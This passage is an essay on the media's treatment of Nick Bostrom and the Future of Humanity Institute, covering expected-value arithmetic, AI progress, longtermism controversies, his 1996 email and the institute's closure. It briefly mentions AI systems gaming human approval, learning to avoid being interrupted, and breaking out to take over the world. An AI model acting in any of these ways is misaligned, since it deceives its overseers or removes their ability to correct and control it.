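Khatchadourian gives a calculation to show why Bostrom thinks his work matters so much. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will thrive across the cosmos, reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of 1 per cent would be worth a hundred billion times a billion (10<sup>20</sup>) present-day lives.

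A billionth of a billionth of 1 per cent is 10<sup>-20</sup>, and the 1 per cent chance is 10<sup>-2</sup>. The expected number of lives saved is therefore the number of future lives multiplied by 10<sup>-22</sup>.

| Future lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> (a trillion) | 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| 10<sup>42</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 10<sup>52</sup> (Bostrom's paper) | 10<sup>30</sup> |

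With a trillion lives, the benefit is one ten-billionth of a life, which is too small to justify funding an institute. "Trillions" might mean the minds alive at any one time, but reaching the 10<sup>42</sup> lives that the answer requires would take 10<sup>30</sup> successive generations of a trillion.

The wrong answer comes from the 2013 paper in which Bostrom also estimated 10<sup>16</sup> lives for a humanity that stays on Earth. He estimates at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers. He gives that estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct, applies the same tiny cut in risk and arrives at 10<sup>20</sup> lives. A reader on an effective altruism forum got 10<sup>30</sup> instead, in a post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Another reader checked the multiplication, agreed and called the difference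 "a minor factor of ten billion".

The error makes Bostrom's case look weaker than it is on his own assumptions, so correcting it doesn't hurt his argument. But it is a bad sign that a result can be wrong by a factor of ten billion, in a journal and then in a magazine famous for its fact-checkers, without affecting anyone's conclusion. The other input to the calculation, the change in extinction risk, is even less certain, because nobody can tell whether a research grant lowers that risk by 10<sup>-20</sup> or raises it by the same amount.

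Bostrom knew that this kind of reasoning can go wrong. In his dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger from another dimension, the unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising a reward so huge that even a minute chance of receiving it outweighs the loss. Khatchadourian mentions the dialogue only as an example of Bostrom's cleverness, and doesn't connect it with the calculation about digital minds, which has the same form.

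A model on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre raises another difficulty. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and the centuries it survives are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, starting with this one. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*². Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*² = *fv*/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, removing this century's risk completely is worth only five times the value of this century, which is a large gain but far less than 10<sup>20</sup> lives. In this model, a more dangerous world makes prevention less valuable, because another danger will probably cause extinction later anyway.

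The model's weak point is its assumption that the risk stays constant. Bostrom had written in 2002 of a critical phase, which suggests a danger humanity might get past. If the risk later falls close to zero, surviving this century could secure an extremely long future, and the limit of 5*v* no longer applies.

### Hinton at the Royal Society

Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google, gave the keynote speech at the London conference. Afterwards Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton didn't expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and said he was in the camp that was hopeless. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect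 of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton answered that a baby can control its mother because she is biologically wired to allow it, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI* quotes him as saying, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," which he no longer believed. The profile suggests that he had mainly changed his mind about when machines would become smarter than people, though news reports presented this as a conversion. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control such a machine, and the doubt became urgent once he stopped believing that it was as far off as 2070.

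Etzioni's prediction also looks wrong now. His ten years ended in 2025, when anyone could discuss almost any subject with a chatbot or have it write working software. He may have meant a machine with every human ability, but "anything remotely like A.I." includes far less capable systems.

### Self-improving code and the year 2050

Khatchadourian wrote that no programmer had ever created code that could substantially improve itself. This was a fair point against the intelligence explosion in 2015, but it no longer is, because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose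 from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The evaluation group METR also found rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR has estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

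This is substantial self-improvement in the sense that matters for Good's argument, although people still take part and the systems mostly improve the next model instead of rewriting themselves. It isn't yet an explosion, which would require each improvement to make the next one come faster. It also doesn't look much like Bostrom's climb from mouse to village idiot to genius, because the systems' abilities are uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so it is hard to say where they would stand on that scale.

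The profile's other testable claim came from a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom had conducted. In the median answer, human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2050. The World Economic Forum explained that the poll defined human-level AI as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific. Bostrom concluded only that it was "not a ridiculous prospect" for AI to reach this level within the lifetime of people already alive.

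That conclusion has held up well, and 2050 now looks late to some forecasters. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

### What was in the newspapers

Two studies examined how AI appeared in the press in these years. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and selected over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

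The share of articles about AI rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked with AI in 2010–2015.

Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of the fear of losing control of AI in thirty years. They counted a paragraph if at least one of three workers marked it as expressing that fear. They checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. However, a steady error rate would not create a rising trend, and they found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

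Fast and Horvitz's study can't isolate the effect of the profile, because it covers a different publication, counts articles by year and ends six months after the profile appeared. The rise in coverage also began six years before the profile. They note that the rise followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, which Horvitz himself had organised.

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos compiled a chronology of public statements from 2014 to 2018 about AI as an existential threat and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He called the speakers "expanding experts", people with real expertise in one field who make pronouncements about another, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In a talk, *AI hype and experts* (2019), he also questioned the expertise behind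 the data in Bostrom's book.

His description fits Musk and Hawking better than the profile, in which Russell, Hinton, Mitchell and Etzioni all speak at length. A chronology can show that a government report repeated a warning after a celebrity gave it, but not what officials would have written otherwise. It also can't separate the effect of one magazine article from the effects of the book and the famous readers that prompted the article.

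*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) uses Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and attributes the spread of fears about AI to public statements by experts, not to any actual disaster. Existential risk became the dominant image of the danger after the last quarter of 2014, about a year before the profile came out, so the profile cannot have caused that shift.

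## Scandal, closure and public opinion: coverage from 2016 to 2026

The coverage was still respectful in the year after the New Yorker's profile. In *Artificial intelligence*, Thornhill (2016) described the institute in the Financial Times as "extraordinary" and compared the way its director, Nick Bostrom, folded his arguments to origami. Bostrom had new evidence that AI was moving quickly: Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. When *Superintelligence* came out two years earlier, this was predicted to take a decade.

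Bostrom told Thornhill that his critics tended to fall into two camps. Some thought the control problem would be easy or would never come up, others thought it was impossible to solve, and neither camp saw a reason to work on it. Bostrom thought it might be hard but solvable, provided enough mathematically talented people started early, and he said the work made sense whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent. This argument is much easier to accept than his calculation about 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, because someone who sees a 1 per cent chance of disaster can want a few dozen people working on the problem without having any opinion about settling other galaxies.

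He also thought it was too early for governments to regulate AI, and worried that OpenAI, then a new non-profit that promised to share its research, might help dictators. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its strongest models, citing competition as well as safety.

British tabloids still preferred stories about robots. Sandberg collected some of their headlines, including one in the Sun about robotic aliens in hibernation and another about "Skynet-style AI", after the machine villain of the Terminator films. He found them funny, but he and his colleagues often worried about too much media exposure, because it took up their time and one misunderstanding could lead to many more.

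### Torres against longtermism

In 2021 Émile Torres attacked the institute's ideas on moral grounds in *Against longtermism*, an essay in Aeon, which had published "Omens" eight years before. Torres had defended longtermism in a book four years earlier, but now called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

Longtermists argue that the far future should be a key moral priority because future people matter as much as people alive now, there may be an enormous number of them, and what people do today can affect how well they live or whether they exist. Strong longtermists, such as the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, go further and think that effects on the far future matter most in the biggest decisions people face today.

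Torres's main objection is that this gives people a reason to accept terrible harm to those alive now. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even if humanity never left the Earth, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million would be worth as much as saving a billion living people. A government that took this calculation literally might be willing to sacrifice nearly that many people for the project.

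Torres also objected to how longtermists rank disasters. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had written that catastrophes such as the world wars, though tragic for the people affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". A few months before the Aeon essay, Torres cited a remark by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Tallinn had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario, in which warming causes more warming, as probably happened on Venus. Tallinn may well be right by Bostrom's definition, but someone who puts existential risks first could then neglect a crisis that ruins billions of lives.

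Defenders of longtermism replied that Torres had attacked only one version of it. According to *Remarks about longtermism*, much of the essay is really a criticism of technological utopianism, which a longtermist need not share, though some early longtermists arguably overemphasized it.

Torres also changed the meaning of a quotation by shortening it to say that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. In the full sentence, from his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gives this priority only "for standard utilitarians", who think the right action is whatever produces the most total well-being. The omission is misleading about the paper, but less so about Bostrom, who had ranked existential risk above every other humanitarian cause when he spoke to Andersen.

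A longtermist can use Bostrom's arithmetic to decide where to give money and still refuse to harm anyone for the sake of the future. Similarly, most people who value saving lives would not kill one patient to get organs for five others. But this limit does not follow from the arithmetic, so it was reasonable of Torres to ask where it comes from.

Torres later grouped longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements under the name TESCREAL, and treated them as a single dangerous ideology. As Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out, people in these movements discuss one another's ideas without necessarily believing them, and an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. This is a good defence of effective altruists in general but a weaker one of Bostrom, who had been an Extropian and a leading transhumanist, and whose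 work helped to inspire longtermism.

### The 1996 email

Some journalists still treated Bostrom mainly as an expert on AI. In July 2022, after a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, The Spectator's *‘How can we be certain a machine isn’t conscious?’* (2022) presented his views on the AI threat. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been planning to give huge sums to longtermist causes, turned out to have defrauded his customers. Ough reports that people from the institute's building, including some institute staff, had spent the summer travelling between Oxford and Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas.

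Two months later, Bostrom was in the news for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he liked blunt statements that were repugnant but correct. His example was the sentence that black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He denied that he disliked black people and said he was going by what he had read about average IQ. He added that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he wrote out what they would hear, using a racial slur.

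Torres had found the email. Bostrom learned that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, and published the email himself with an apology dated 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message "disgusting", said it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and recalled that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some enhancements.

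Many effective altruists disliked the apology. One reader, in *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, complained that Bostrom seemed more concerned with limiting the damage than with the people he was apologising to, and that he might still hold such views to some degree. The apology doesn't rule this out, because Bostrom rejects the email as a whole without saying whether he now thinks its claim about intelligence is false. Declining to judge a scientific question outside your expertise is usually sensible, but he had answered this one confidently in 1996, and readers wanted to know if he had changed his mind.

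*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quoted the offending sentence in its headline. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* introduced Bostrom as one of the world's most celebrated philosophers, famous for the simulation argument.

Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* linked Bostrom's email to longtermism, which critics had called eugenicist partly because of his concern about "dysgenic pressures". In the 2002 paper, he had considered whether civilisation might decline because less intellectually talented people had more children, but concluded that genetic change was so slow that other developments would overtake it before it mattered. The passage is therefore weak evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism.

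Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. The university told him on 10 August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he later added to the apology. This finding received less attention than the email. When the institute closed, Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* mentioned the email, the apology and the backlash, but not the result of the investigation.

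### Why the institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024 and, in its closing statement, blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford told Cherwell that closing the institute had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their important contribution, but did not give a reason for the closure.

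The Guardian's headline was "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Musk had given about £1 million in 2015, but the institute's most important later funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted £13.3 million in 2018 alone. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, Ough (2025) accused the newspaper of making the most of a single gift from "its favourite folk devil".

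On 28 April the Observer, the Guardian's sister paper, published a longer and more hostile article, *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024). The title came from Torres, who had also called the institute's outlook a "noxious ideology". Anthony wrote that the institute had shut "without warning", although the hiring freeze had lasted more than three years. Torres suggested in the article that the email had been the last straw for the university.

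The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its size in 2017. But the decision not to renew the contracts came only months after the investigation, and the scandal may have left the institute with fewer defenders. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked whether the email had played any part in the closure, the university said it had not. It told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but because it had just cleared him, it would have had good reason not to cite the email even if the email had mattered.

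There is much more evidence of a long quarrel over administration. Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the effort needed to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent because the institute couldn't hire people. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 and had an offer of funding, but accepting the money through the university was too difficult.

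The institute was also hard to work with. Its staff used the wrong email service and travelled without risk assessments, and they once left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 in a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues did not put enough effort into university politics.

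The institute's size made its relationship with the faculty worse. It had grown to around 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, and was bigger than the faculty that housed it. The faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a passage comparing the institute to a fish on a coral reef that had grown too big for its hole.

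The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject. When it closed Bostrom's institute, it kept the Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill and did more conventional academic work on related questions. Ough also points out that within four months Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI. His account relies heavily on former staff, because the faculty's chair declined to speak to him and the university sent only a short statement. Even so, Sandberg's admissions and Cotton-Barratt's letter are fairly trustworthy, because they count against the institute and come from people who wanted it to succeed. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Toby Ord called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

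Effective altruists disagreed about how much harm the Observer article would do. One called it a vague collection of barely connected anecdotes that would persuade nobody. Another refused to open it and correctly guessed that it quoted Torres. A third was more worried, because many readers would never have heard of effective altruism. This person wanted someone to write a calm reply about people like Ord, who live frugally and give away much of what they earn.

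### What the obituaries said about AI

Anthony introduced the institute's work on AI through Bostrom's bestseller and the technology billionaires who admired it. In contrast, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* described the whole institute as an organisation for studying the dangers of AI, leaving out its work on pandemics, human enhancement and alien life. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* called effective altruism, longtermism, enhancement and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies, especially when combined with AI". It also wrongly said the institute had evolved into the study of enhancement, which was where it began.

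Ough described the research in more detail. Jan Leike, who had worked at the institute, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and developers reward the model for answers that the second program scores highly. The method has the same weakness as the button in Daniel Dewey's example, because a model can learn to win approval without being right. Owain Evans and two younger researchers made a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers. Stuart Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to train a machine so that it doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted.

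The institute's share of the credit is hard to judge, because Leike did his best-known work after he left and might have done it anyway. But the list contradicts the common complaint that Bostrom's colleagues only told stories about the distant future. The Observer's opening paragraphs mentioned that the institute was popular in Silicon Valley, but not that some of its former researchers had helped to make the technology there behave better.

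Ough's 2025 chapter includes sharper criticism than his earlier history. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told him that much of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She thinks it was a mistake to divide existential risk into separate dangers such as AI and pandemics, because the same institutions and incentives help produce many of them. In factory farming, for example, a few companies receive the profits, while everyone bears the risk that a new disease will spread from the animals. Former colleagues usually reply that a small institute has little hope of changing such things quickly.

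Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, thinks Bostrom's picture of a single AI that breaks out and takes over the world is out of date, because a world with many AI systems now seems likely. He added that it would be harsh to call this a mistake, since hardly any meaningful AI existed at the time. Bostrom had also discussed worlds with many competing AIs in *Superintelligence*, but reporters paid more attention to his example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

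In 2015 Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman would have been less eager to build superintelligence if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

### What headlines do to readers

Critics often complain that stories of AI doom distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and were then asked how worried they were about different risks.

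Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger must displace worry about another. It also shows that journalism can change opinions about AI risk, at least briefly. However, newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so existential risk could still crowd out other subjects there. Seeing a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from choosing to read a long profile of a philosopher.

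An AP-NORC poll found that by October 2026 most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Someone can think this because they fear for their job or their children's education, without having heard of Bostrom. Those who do fear extinction may have got the idea from Geoffrey Hinton, a film or using a chatbot. To measure the effect of "Omens" or "The Doomsday Invention", researchers would have had to question readers before and after they read the article and compare them with similar people who hadn't read it. It is too late to do that for the original readers.
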